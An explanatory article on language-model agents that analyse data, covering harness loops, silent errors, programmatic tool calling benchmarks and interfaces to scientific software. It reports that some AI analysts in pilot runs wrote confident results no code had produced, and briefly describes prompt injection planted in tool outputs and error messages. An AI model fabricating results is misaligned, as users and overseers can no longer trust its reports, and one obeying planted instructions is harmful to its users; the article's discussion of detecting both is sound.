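# Data analysis by language-model agents: how reliable the code is, how agents use specialist tools, and how results can be checked

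## What does a language model do when it analyses data with code and tools?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text, including program code. Given a spreadsheet and a question, a current model can write a program to answer the question, have ordinary software run it, read the output, and rewrite the program if something went wrong. People use such systems to clean tables, fit statistical models, draw charts and write up the results. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a system a data agent. Its definition requires several steps, where later steps can depend on the results of earlier ones, so it excludes a model that writes one database query and stops.

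An *agent* is a language model running in a loop in which it outputs an action, receives the result and then outputs the next action. The software around the model, called the *harness*, passes the model its instructions, runs its code and returns the results. The model produces only text and cannot open a file itself, so the harness performs every action on the computer by finding requests in the model's output and carrying them out.

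Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, which also call a language model but follow a sequence of steps that a developer fixed in advance. Data analysis tends to need an agent, because the second step depends on what is in the file.

### One run, from request to answer

In an invented example, a file has two rows. Region A has a labour force of 10,000 and an unemployment rate of 10%. Region B has a labour force of 90,000 and an unemployment rate of 4%. A user asks an agent for the national unemployment rate.

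The harness first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will read. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI. The prompt contains the user's request, general instructions, the location of the agent's working folder, and a list of tools. Each tool comes with a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the fields in a request and their types. The schema for Codex's shell tool, which runs commands on the computer, requires a command and has optional fields that include the working folder and a time limit.

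The model answers with a *tool call*: a request, in a fixed format, that the harness run a named function with given arguments. A sensible opening call prints the first lines of the file. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the prompt, with an identifier that ties it to the call, then sends the whole lengthened prompt back to the model. Now the model has the column names, and it writes a short Python program:

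```python
import pandas as pd
df = pd.read_csv("regions.csv")
print(df["unemployment_rate"].mean())
```

Python stops with an error. The file stores the rates as the text strings "10%" and "4%", and text has no mean. The harness adds the error message to the prompt like any other output, and the model revises the program:

```python
rate = df["unemployment_rate"].str.rstrip("%").astype(float)
print(rate.mean())
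```

This version prints 7.0. The model writes a message to the user giving the national unemployment rate as 7%, and the run is over.

In Bolin's description, the loop repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting a tool. It ends then even if the message is false. Harnesses often add cruder limits. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave each AI analyst a shell, a file editor and a Python session that kept its variables between calls, and they cut off every run at 250 messages or 60 minutes.

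The *trace* of a run is the full record of the model's messages, code, tool calls and outputs. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some analysts wrote confident reports of results that no code had produced, and others repeated published findings from their training data without analysing the file. Both problems are hard to spot in a polished final report, so the researchers had another model read each trace and compare the reported numbers with what the code had printed.

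During the run, the prompt is the agent's working copy of the trace, and it keeps growing. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle at once, and an agent that makes hundreds of calls can fill it. Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length. This is probably a real hazard in a long analysis, because the shortened history may leave out a detail the agent still needs, such as a note about units from an early output.

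The code normally runs in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files and network connections a program can reach. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that running generated programs is a security risk because they are often incorrect. Their sandbox kept programs from altering the host machine, reaching sensitive resources or sending data out. A sandbox may not cover every tool. The Codex CLI sandbox, for example, applies to its own shell tool, but external tools that a user connects have to enforce their own limits. A sandbox also protects only the computer and does not check the analysis, so it would not change the 7% figure.

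### Seven per cent, and no error message

The right answer is 4.6%. Region A has 1,000 unemployed people and region B has 3,600, which makes 4,600 in a combined labour force of 100,000. The program averaged 10% and 4%, which gave region A's labour force of 10,000 the same weight as region B's 90,000.

The size of the mistake follows a simple rule. Write $n_i$ for the labour force of region $i$ and $r_i$ for its unemployment rate, with bars for plain averages over regions. Then

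$$\text{national rate} = \frac{\sum_i n_i r_i}{\sum_i n_i} = \bar r + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(n, r)}{\bar n}$$

where the covariance is the average over regions of $(n_i - \bar n)(r_i - \bar r)$. The program computed only $\bar r$. That equals the national rate when size and unemployment are uncorrelated across regions. Here the larger region has the lower rate, the last term is −2.4 percentage points, and the program overshoots by that amount.

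The table has only two rows so that a reader can redo the sums, and a strong current model would probably weight the rates in a table this small without being reminded. In a file of three thousand counties, at the tenth step of a longer program, the mistake would be easier to miss, because the same line of code would still run without an error and 7% is a believable unemployment rate.

A *silent error* is a wrong result from code that ran normally and gave no sign of failure. The run above contained two mistakes. The text in the rate column produced an error message, and the model fixed it one step later, but the missing weights produced a number with no error message. Because the model revises in response to what the code returns, it had nothing to prompt it to fix the second mistake. Zhou and colleagues use the term "silent failure" for a slightly wider class that includes incomplete outputs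 and runs that time out without a useful result. They add that even visible errors are less helpful in data work than one might hope, because the message often describes a symptom that appears well after the step that caused it.

It is therefore worth splitting the word "correct" into three questions.

- **Did the code run?** The revised program did.
- **Does it compute what its author intended?** If the model intended to average the regional rates, yes. Had it intended to weight them by labour force and picked up the wrong column, the program would still have run, and the answer here would be no.
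- **Does that answer the question asked?** No. The user asked what share of the country's labour force is out of work, and the average of the regional rates is another quantity.

Statisticians call the exact quantity that an analysis is supposed to estimate the *estimand*. The program in the example correctly calculates the wrong estimand. If somebody wanted to know how the typical region is doing, with each region counted once, 7% would be the right answer and 4.6% would be wrong. So nobody can tell whether the program is wrong without also knowing the question, and many requests that analysts get are less precise than "the national unemployment rate".

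### Where the method comes from

Program synthesis, the idea of having a computer write the program, is older than language models. Early systems left much of the work to the user. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) presented Sketch, a language in which a programmer writes a partial program with holes in it and a separate *specification*, a precise statement of what the finished program must do. *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2009) gives a small example in which a function multiplies x by a hole, the specification requires the result to equal x + x, and the synthesiser fills the hole with 2.

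It finds such values with its own loop. One component proposes values that work on a handful of inputs, and a checker then searches for an input on which the resulting program fails. If the checker finds one, the loop adds that input to the handful and repeats until the checker finds no more failures. The finished program is guaranteed to match the specification for every input within the set bounds, but the programmer must still judge whether the specification is right.

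Most people who work with data will never write a specification. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, studied spreadsheet help forums and found that users mostly explained what they wanted by giving examples. One user wanted to extract phone numbers from messy lines of text. An expert suggested taking the twelve characters after a closing bracket, which worked on the sample row but failed on a row without that bracket. The expert's next program found the first hyphen and took it along with the three characters before it and the eight after. On a row containing the name GEDA-MARY, that program returns "EDA-MARY 100" instead of a phone number, with no error message. The user caught the mistake by looking at the results.

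Gulwani's system did the expert's job by building programs that fit the user's examples, and Microsoft shipped the work in Office 2013 as Excel's Flash Fill feature. The approach has an inherent weakness, because many different programs fit the same few rows and may give different results on the next one. To address this, Gulwani kept the user involved by having the system point out inputs for which another example would help.

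Language models let the user describe the task in a sentence. Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called Codex on 159 gigabytes of Python code from the public site GitHub. They tested it on 164 hand-written problems, each with a short description of the function wanted, and judged the programs by unit tests, which compare a program's output with a known answer for chosen inputs. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3, a general model of the time, solved none. When Codex made a hundred attempts at each problem, at least one attempt passed the tests for 70.2% of the problems. However, Codex does not provide the guarantee that Sketch did. Each problem had 7.7 tests on average, and passing them suggests, but does not prove, that a program also works on other inputs.

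Researchers next used code for reasoning as well as for software. Models in 2022 could often plan a calculation but get the arithmetic wrong. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had Codex answer word problems by writing a Python program, which the Python interpreter then ran. On a standard set of school maths problems, this raised accuracy to 72.0%, from 65.6% for step-by-step reasoning in prose. When the researchers replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits, accuracy fell to 23.1% with prose reasoning but only to 61.2% with programs.

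Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, also handed the arithmetic to an interpreter, then examined 198 failures on numerical questions about financial tables and text. In 47% the program had assigned the wrong values to its variables, in 33% the logic was wrong, and in 15% both were. They judged the remaining answers to be correct. The interpreter prevented miscalculation, but it couldn't correct a program that took the wrong figure from the table or combined the right figures using the wrong formula, which is also what happened with the two regions.

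These programs ran once, at the end. The loop came from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted a model to alternate between written thoughts, actions and observations. For questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles, the model could search for a page, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer. In a hand-labelled sample of failures, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% when the model reasoned alone and none when it could look things up. But errors of reasoning, including repeating the same step, rose from 16% of failures to 47%, and accuracy was slightly lower with lookups (27.4% against 29.4%). The same method did better than reasoning alone on a fact-checking test, so the mixed result is not a reason to reject the loop. It suggests that outside feedback corrects the mistakes it bears on, but that other mistakes can still occur.

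ReAct relied on examples in the prompt, whereas *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained the model to call tools. The model first inserted possible calls to a calculator, a search engine and three other tools into ordinary text. The researchers ran these calls, kept those whose results improved its prediction of the following words by a set margin, and trained the model further on the text with those calls included. When the trained model finished writing a call, software paused generation, inserted the result and let the model continue. Present-day harnesses work in the same basic way, but they use a schema for each tool and allow many calls per task, where Toolformer allowed one.

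In September 2025, *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) described coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI (which reuses the name of the 2021 model) as able to run the code they were writing, correct errors and try experiments. An agent with a shell can run a statistics package as easily as a compiler, so it can be used for data analysis as well as software development. Bertran and colleagues' AI analysts, for instance, are ReAct agents with a Python session. Other software is provided to the model as separate functions, each with its own schema. Depending on the harness, the model calls these functions one by one or from inside a program that it writes.

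## Should a model call tools one at a time or write a program that calls them?

A harness can let a model call outside functions separately and read every result, or let it write a short program that makes the calls and prints only what the model needs to see. The second method, called *programmatic tool calling*, usually saves money when a task involves many calls or large results, and it tends to improve accuracy on those tasks too. It offers little benefit for one or two quick lookups.

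### One call at a time

Developers also call the first method function calling. Each function has a name, a description in ordinary English, and a schema, which is normally in JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. These few lines of text in the prompt are the only information the model has about the function.

Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *Code Mode*, Varda and Pai, two engineers at the network company Cloudflare, describe the tokens that make up a tool call. Developers train the model to output a special token that opens the call, then the function's name and arguments as JSON, then another special token that closes it. The harness returns the result between other special tokens.

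The model itself chooses the function by generating its name as text, like any other output, based on the request and the descriptions in the prompt. It then generates the arguments. Wording therefore matters a good deal. According to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel". A schema can also omit information the model needs. For example, it may require a due date as text without specifying whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". In Anthropic's internal tests, adding a few sample calls to the tool definitions raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72% to 90%.

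Software can rule out badly formed calls altogether. At each step a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. With *constrained output*, the software works out which tokens could still lead to text that fits a grammar, meaning a set of rules for what counts as well formed, and it removes the others. If $p(t \mid s)$ is the model's probability for token $t$ after the text $s$, and $A(s)$ is the set of tokens that the grammar allows there, the model draws its next token from

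$$p'(t \mid s) = \frac{p(t \mid s)}{\sum_{u \in A(s)} p(u \mid s)} \quad \text{for } t \in A(s),$$

and every other token has probability zero. Suppose an averaging tool has a field called `weight_by` that accepts only "labour_force" or "none". The model can't misspell the option or invent a third one. It can still pick "none" when the user wants a national unemployment rate, and then the tool returns the same 7% as the faulty program in the earlier example. The grammar prevents mistakes that would have produced an error message anyway, and leaves most of the silent ones.

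Connecting an agent to an outside system used to take custom code for each pairing. Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to replace that code, and its *Code execution with MCP* describes the protocol as an open standard for these connections. A program called an MCP server gives any compatible agent the names, descriptions and argument schemas of its tools, then runs the agent's requests and returns the results. The developers of the agent and the server don't need to coordinate. But *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard does not specify how much of this text the model should see. Existing harnesses put the full schemas and the full results into the prompt.

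In one of Anthropic's examples, the definitions of 58 tools from five servers take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has asked for anything. One remedy is to load only a search tool at the start and add other definitions when the model searches for them. On internal tests with large tool libraries, this raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74%, and that of the later Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. The smaller gain for the newer model suggests that models are getting better at ignoring irrelevant tools, although two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend.

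### The same job as a program

To let the model call tools from a program it writes, the harness provides a *stub* for each tool. The model calls the stub like an ordinary function with typed arguments, and the stub only forwards the call to the real tool.

Suppose a statistics office runs a server with a tool called `get_region`, which returns a region's labour force and unemployment rate. For the two regions in the earlier example, a model that calls tools directly would output two requests:

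```json
{"name": "get_region", "arguments": {"region": "A"}}
{"name": "get_region", "arguments": {"region": "B"}}
```

The harness adds both records to the prompt. The model then has to combine four numbers correctly, either in its own text or by copying them into another call. With stubs, it can write this instead:

```python
unemployed = labour_force = 0
for name in ["A", "B"]:
    r = get_region(region=name)
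    unemployed += r["labour_force"] * r["unemployment_rate"]
    labour_force += r["labour_force"]
print(unemployed / labour_force)
```

The program prints 0.046, the correct answer. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a version in which the program pauses at each tool call, the harness runs the tool, and the program resumes with the result. The two records never enter the prompt. With three thousand counties, the model would still read one number from the same loop, whereas with separate calls it would read three thousand records.

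When a program processes the data, the model can miss errors that it might have noticed by reading the records. Suppose the server returns 0 for region A because its labour force figure is missing. The program then prints 0.04, which is region B's rate, and gives no error message. A model that read both records might notice the zero, but the program will detect it only if the model wrote a check for it. Anthropic advises against using programs for tasks in which the model should see and reason about all the intermediate results. One compromise in data analysis is to have the program print row counts, missing values and a few sample records along with the answer.

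The idea of using code for all of an agent's actions comes largely from *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a method called CodeAct. The study compared Python, JSON and plain text as formats for tool calls, using 17 models and 82 tasks that typically needed several calls to several tools. Python had the highest success rate, or tied for it, with 12 of the models. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python, 53.7% with plain text and 52.4% with JSON, and it needed about two fewer turns per task with Python. The formats were much closer when a task needed only one call.

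Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the advantage of programs. A program has loops and variables, so one action can replace many tool calls. Models also saw a lot of code in training, whereas developers had to teach them the tool-call format separately. Loops and variables don't help in the single-call test, so its mixed results suggest that familiarity with code accounts for less of the advantage than loops and variables do.

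### A test with 14 models

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much newer comparison, using 309 entries from version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. The 14 models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, were released between November 2024 and July 2026. Each model did the entries once with JSON calls and once by writing a single Python script that used stubs.

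Programs did better than JSON calls for 10 models and equally well for one. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra gained the most, with Sol rising from 72.2% with JSON to 82.8% with programs. But much of Sol's gain made up for unusually poor JSON calls, since even GPT-4o, the oldest model in the test, scored 81.9% with JSON.

Across all 14 models, programs averaged 77.0%, slightly below the 78.6% for JSON, because three OpenAI models did very badly with programs. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini both fell to 55.0%, and GPT-4.1 fell to 62.1%. These models often wrote the two characters `\n` where the script needed a real line break, an error that makes Python reject the whole script before running it. The other 11 models averaged 82.3% with programs and 78.0% with JSON.

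Patel and colleagues conclude that success with programs depends on a model's generation. I doubt

 that age is the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4-mini came out seven months after GPT-5-nano, which had no trouble with line breaks. The test also makes the fault look worse than it would be in ordinary use. Each model had one attempt, and a script that crashed scored zero. A normal agent would have received the error message and could have tried again, as the agent in the earlier example did when its column turned out to contain text.

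The line-break fault also hurt programs in the two main categories of parallel calls, where a request needs several independent calls. Programs averaged 71.4% in these categories, compared with 85.5% for JSON. Patel and colleagues say that the gap narrows without the three models, but not that it closes. Programs were ahead by about 10 points in one category of requests from real users, where the model had to choose among several functions.

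A further test raised the number of parallel calls to as many as 48. Most models made all of them in either format, but GPT-5 scored 71.9% with JSON and 96.9% with programs. When the number was raised further for Claude Sonnet 5, it was perfect with JSON up to 70 calls, fell to 75% at 72, and scored zero at 100. With a program it still made all 100 calls, since a loop is no harder to write for 100 items than for ten. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 calls with JSON, so the limit doesn't apply to every model.

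Adding functions to the prompt affected accuracy less than would be expected from Anthropic's earlier figures. When Patel and colleagues added unrelated functions until the prompt contained 128, JSON accuracy fell by 2.3 points on average. Program accuracy rose by 5.5 points, but nearly all of that gain came from the three models with the line-break fault. The average change for the other 11 was about half a point. Unrelated functions are probably easier to ignore than near-duplicates, so a large library of similar tools could still reduce accuracy.

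The test's most serious limitation is in how it handles chains of calls, where one function needs the result of another. Its stubs only return their own arguments, so the stub for the circumference of a circle returns the radius. In one task, the model must find the circumference of a circle of radius 7 and then the perimeter of a square whose side is that length. In the published example, the model's script calls the circumference function, ignores the returned value, computes $2\pi \times 7$ itself and passes that number to the perimeter function.

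The chaining test measures whether a model can do the intermediate calculation from its own knowledge, which no model can do with an unemployment rate that exists only in a database. The test therefore provides little evidence of whether a program handles returned data correctly. Writing programs raised the scores of six models, left one unchanged and lowered seven. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 80.8% to 96.2%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.5% to 73.1%. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to settings where later calls depend on returned values, which includes most data analysis.

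### When the tools return real data

Two other studies used tools that return data the model has to work with. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents on simulated versions of services such as email, spreadsheets and the database BigQuery, varying the amount of data in them while keeping the tasks the same. At the 128,000-token setting, it compared ordinary agents with agents that could also write programs to call the tools. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested three small models with downloadable weights in a simulated company with 42 tools. Its 119 tasks included adding up invoices and looking up one record to find another. Both studies judged success by the final state of the simulated services.

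| Study | Model | Separate calls | With programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 38.7% | 49.3% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 21.3% | 30.7% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.7% | 24.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.0% | 40.0% |
| Rai | Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% |
| | Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% |

All seven models did better when they wrote programs to call the tools, though Gemma's gain could be due to chance. Each of Zeng and colleagues' figures comes from only 75 runs, so GPT-5.2's improvement amounts to eight more successes. The implementation also matters. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 49.3% when the researchers replaced their own programmatic calling with Anthropic's.

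Zeng and colleagues describe failures that suggest why programs help. One agent, searching a shop's catalogue of more than 200 products, fetched the first page of 100, found no match and stopped. Another read a machine's vibration value correctly as 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46. A loop can fetch every page, and a variable keeps its value, so a correct program avoids both mistakes.

Rai's main comparison changed two things at once, because the agents that wrote programs also searched for their tools, while the others had all 42 tool definitions in the prompt. Rai also ran a fairer comparison, in which a small model first selected the relevant tools in both conditions. The agents that wrote programs still did better, by 98.3% to 82.4% for Qwen, 93.3% to 86.6% for Gemma and 67.2% to 56.3% for Nemotron. However, the 119 tasks came from only 21 templates, and once Rai allowed for that,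 the benefit on a combined score of success, cost and speed was statistically clear only for Qwen.

Rai also found that programs can depend on documentation of what each tool returns. A model writing a program has to know in advance what a result will look like, such as whether a function returns a list or a single record and what the fields are called, whereas a model making separate calls sees each result before deciding what to do with it. Rai's stubs included handwritten notes with this information. Without the notes, Gemma's success rate fell from 89.1% to 66.4% and Nemotron's from 55.5% to 16.0%, both well below their scores with separate calls. Qwen's hardly changed. Varda and Pai's example stubs would leave a model without this information, since they give the type of every argument but allow the result to be anything. Developers who want models to write programs should document what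 each tool returns, and a model can also print one result before writing the full loop.

In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) removed the usual tools for searching and editing files from Claude Code and Codex CLI, leaving each with a single tool that ran code. They tested the agents on 93 computing tasks, many in data science, and 100 repairs to existing software. Success rates stayed within three percentage points of those with the cheapest alternative set of tools. Costs fell by 24.6% for Claude Code on the computing tasks and by 19.9% for Codex on the repairs. The other two differences, a 6.7% saving for Codex on the computing tasks and a 14.4% increase for Claude Code on the repairs, could be due to chance. The agents could already run code before the restriction, so the results show the effect of removing the other tools and are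 compatible with the gains that Zeng and colleagues found from adding programs.

### Savings in tokens

Companies charge for models by the token, and the savings they advertise from having models write programs vary widely. Anthropic's figure of 98.7% comes from a single worked example, in which an agent copies a meeting transcript from one service to another and loads 2,000 tokens instead of 150,000. *Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare post by Carey, reports that describing the company's more than 2,500 operations as separate tools would take 1.17 million tokens. Two tools, one that runs code to search the list of operations and one that runs code to use them, take about 1,000. That comparison counts only the definitions loaded at the start, not the tokens the model spends on searching, and it does not measure whether the agent completes its tasks.

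The gains are smaller when measured on whole tasks. On a project-management test with 75 tools, Anthropic found that programs cut billed input tokens by about 38% without changing accuracy. On a test of customer-service conversations with one or two calls per turn, programs cost about 8% more and scores were again unchanged. In Patel and colleagues' test of parallel calls, programs became cheaper only at about 26 calls, because the instructions for writing them also take up space. Rai's agents saved 70% to 90%, partly because their prompts no longer included every tool definition.

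### Choosing a format and running the code safely

For most data analysis, a program is the better default. Analysts filter tables, join them and repeat the same step over many groups, and a program can do all of this without passing the rows through the model. It can also look up hundreds of records or search long logs this way.

Separate calls suit quick lookups and tasks in which the model must interpret each result before choosing the next step, such as reading a study's documentation to find out how the researchers coded missing answers. They are also better when a person should approve an action before it happens. Separate calls can also allow stricter checks on their format, because Anthropic's strict setting for schemas does not work with tools that a program calls. An agent can use both formats in one run, reading the documentation with separate calls and then processing the data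 with a program.

Programs need a sandbox, while separate calls to trusted tools may not need one. Anthropic also recommends limiting computing resources and monitoring what the code does. The sandbox must let the program reach outside tools but nothing else. In Cloudflare's design, the program has no internet connection and can contact the outside world only through the stubs. Software outside the sandbox holds the access keys for each service and adds them to the requests, so the program has no keys to leak.

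A web page or database record may contain instructions that an attacker planted for the model to read. Felendler and colleagues warn that error messages, which the model uses when it rewrites its program, can carry such instructions too. Developers should therefore treat everything a tool returns as untrusted, and programs should never run returned text as code.

A program can still misuse any function that it has permission to call. If one of the stubs deletes records, a loop with a faulty condition can delete thousands of them before the model reads any output. An agent that only analyses data rarely needs such a function, so the simplest protection is read-only access.

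## How should specialist software be presented to a model?

Many scientific programs have their own input languages, so a developer who connects one to an agent has to decide how much of that language the model should write. If the language is obscure, it is usually safer for the model to fill in a few typed fields and for ordinary code to write the input file from them. If the work can be done in Python or with a familiar command-line program, a special interface seems to add little accuracy. Operating a program through its windows and menus is slow and still often fails, so it makes most sense when the software has no other interface.

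*Native syntax* means the commands or input files that a program reads directly. With a *structured interface*, the model supplies values for named fields of fixed types, and ordinary code turns them into native syntax. The main options divide the work as follows.

| Presentation | What the model must get right | What ordinary software takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Native syntax | The scientific choices, and every command, keyword and unit | Running the program |
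| Structured interface | The value of each field | Writing the input file, converting units, checking allowed values |
| Workbench of ready-made tools | Which tools to run, in what order, with what settings | The analysis code, its installation, a record of the steps |
| Written instructions | Choosing and following them, plus whatever the interface underneath requires | Loading the text and running any scripts that come with it |
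| Graphical screen | Reading the display, finding the controls, clicking in the right order | The calculation itself |

### Native commands against typed fields

The most direct comparison comes from particle physics. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) tested 42 deployments, each a particular model served in a particular way. The software was MadGraph, which simulates particle collisions; Pythia 8, which simulates the resulting sprays of particles; and Delphes, which simulates a detector.

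Each model answered five requests in two formats, once as native commands and once as JSON with named fields for the same information. It had a single reply each time, with no tools or error messages. The prompt described the JSON fields, but the output was not constrained to match them. Fixed code checked every reply and passed it only if all the critical items were right, such as the particles, the beam energies and the number of events.

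| Request | Passes in native syntax | Passes with typed fields |
|---|---|---|
| Electron–positron pair | 6 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Top-quark pair | 4 of 42 | 33 of 42 |
| Higgs boson plus a jet | 6 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Run settings with filters on the particles | 5 of 42 | 39 of 42 |
| Workflow through all three programs | 0 of 42 | 17 of 42 |
| Total | 21 of 210 | 159 of 210 |

The average score, which gives partial credit, rose for 41 of the 42 deployments. Eleven went from passing none of the five requests to passing all of them. Models with fewer than 50 billion parameters passed 81 of 125 attempts, up from 2, and the eight closed commercial models passed 38 of 40, up from 12. Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, the only deployment that got worse, often failed to produce any readable JSON.

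Part of this gap comes from the scoring. Chat models often wrap code in a Markdown fence, a line of three backticks above and below it. The scorers for typed fields removed the fence before checking the content, while the scorers for native syntax failed any reply that contained one. Singh and Vempati therefore rescored stored replies from 17 locally run deployments, which gave 85 matched pairs. When they removed the fences from both formats, native syntax passed 11 times and typed fields 72 times. When they left the fences in both, native syntax passed 2 times and typed fields 20 times.

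At least for those 17, typed fields did six to ten times better under equal treatment. The hosted models produced most of the native passes, and nobody has rescored them in the same way. The total of 21 is probably too low, but the audit makes it very unlikely that wrapping explains most of the difference.

Singh and Vempati also sorted the mistakes in all eight native tasks of the benchmark, where 306 of 336 replies failed. Of these failures, 302 contained a syntax or formatting error, and the other four failed on physics alone. Many models, for example, wrote the antitop quark as `tbar` or `anti-t` instead of `t~`, the name MadGraph uses.

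Physics errors still occurred in 187 of the failures if a missing value counts as an error, and in 41 if only a wrong value counts. The difference is large because a model that leaves out the beam energy may not have known it was needed, or may have written an explanation instead of a file. On the stricter count, 119 failures involved only syntax or format.

### Thirteen TeV or twenty-six

Suppose a physicist asks for proton collisions at 13 TeV. That figure is the total energy of the collision, but MadGraph's settings take the energy of each beam, in GeV. For two equal beams that meet head-on,

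$$E_{\text{beam}} = \frac{E_{\text{total}}}{2} = \frac{13{,}000\ \text{GeV}}{2} = 6{,}500\ \text{GeV},$$

so the correct commands are:

```text
set ebeam1 6500
set ebeam2 6500
```

A model that copies 13000 into both lines simulates collisions at 26 TeV, twice the requested energy. MadGraph accepts both values, so it runs normally and reports a production rate for the wrong energy. This is a silent error, like the 7% unemployment rate.

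A typed field prevents the mistake only if somebody defines it well. The sample schema in HEPToolBench has a field called `beam_energy_gev`, so the model still has to halve the collision energy. *HEPLocalAgent 1.0* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) describes an agent by the same two physicists that keeps the collision energy and the beam energy separate and does the division in code, so the physicist's 13 TeV goes in unchanged. A good general rule is for wrappers to define each field in the terms that users normally use and leave the conversion to software.

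A file that passes HEPToolBench may still be useless, because the benchmark checks files without running them. Using typed fields, 35 deployments passed the request for a Higgs boson plus a jet. When Singh and Vempati ran that process in their agent, MadGraph stopped, because the process does not occur at the level of approximation it was using. That failure was visible, but passing also doesn't show whether the simulation suits the scientific question, which no field can record.

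### How much do the fields themselves contribute?

The list of fields in the typed prompts also served as a checklist of every item the answer needed, whereas with the native prompts the model had to work out which settings to write. Singh and Vempati did not test a native prompt with the same list, which would separate the effect of the checklist from that of the format.

They compared their agent with two simpler methods, using four locally run models and 61 matched cases. The models succeeded twice when they wrote native syntax directly, 8 times when they filled in typed fields that code turned into a file, and 52 times with the full agent. In the full agent, code also searches the user's own words for anything it can recognise with confidence, such as an energy with units, a number of events or a process written in MadGraph's notation. If the model's value differs from the user's, the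 code replaces it with the user's. It then checks for unsupported or inconsistent settings.

The test that gave 8 of 61 used one general set of fields for every request instead of a set designed for each, and its requests were worded in varied ways, so it did not repeat the test that gave 159 of 210. Still, the increase from 8 to 52 suggests that much of the benefit of a wrapper comes from the code around the fields. This code can recover only what users state explicitly, so the result of a loosely worded request still depends on how the model interprets it.

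### A workbench of ready-made tools

In biology the interface made almost no difference. Galaxy is an open-source workbench with thousands of analysis tools that people can run without writing code. *Putting AI agents to the test with Galaxy* (Qiu, Lyra and Goecks, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5, and the Sol and Luna versions of GPT-5.6 on 160 bioinformatics tasks. Each model did every task three times with Galaxy and three times by writing its own code, for 3,840 runs in all.

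| Benchmark | Tasks | With Galaxy | With custom code |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkflowBench | 10 | 98.2% | 94.6% |
| BixBench-Verified-50 | 50 | 87.7% | 87.2% |
| CompBioBench | 100 | 87.0% | 86.7% |

BixBench-Verified-50 derives from BixBench, which the research organisation FutureHouse built around open-ended analyses of real biological data. In the example task from CompBioBench, the agent must work out the mix of species in a single-cell dataset and which tissue each came from. The gap of 0.3 points on CompBioBench amounts to about four runs in 1,200. The gap is larger on WorkflowBench, but that benchmark has only ten tasks, and the Galaxy team built it from Galaxy's own workflows.

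The two conditions also overlapped, because Galaxy lets users add small tools of their own and the agents wrote such tools in roughly 30% to 40% of tasks. Some of the Galaxy results are therefore partly results for custom code. Agents tend to switch between interfaces when they can. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared MCP tools with the command line on a software task and found that only six of 21 runs used nothing but the MCP tools supplied.

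Qiu and colleagues found that agents failed through a mixture of missing biological knowledge and technical mistakes. In one task, agents had to find the odd one out among ten files of genetic sequences. Most did not think of a useful analysis, and those that did ran it in a way that did not reveal the outlier. A catalogue of tools does not make up for missing biological knowledge, though Galaxy does keep a history of each analysis that a scientist can inspect afterwards.

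### Why the two results differ

The physics models had to answer in one reply, while the biology agents could read an error message and try again. This probably explains much of the difference, because a program normally rejects bad syntax with an error message.

*HepScript* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a few retries can recover. It presents a small language for data analysis at BESIII, a particle detector in Beijing. The language falls between typed fields and native code. The model writes a short description of the analysis, with commands such as "select photon", and a translator produces the long C++ programs that the experiment's software needs. No model had seen the language in training, so the prompt contained a full manual and a worked example.

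Two models read published papers and wrote the corresponding HepScript code. An attempt succeeded if the code ran and an expert judged the physics correct. The models' success rates were 47% and 43% at first, 88% and 91% after one round of error messages, and around 95% for both after three rounds. About three-quarters of the initial failures were misuses of the language, such as calls to functions that did not exist.

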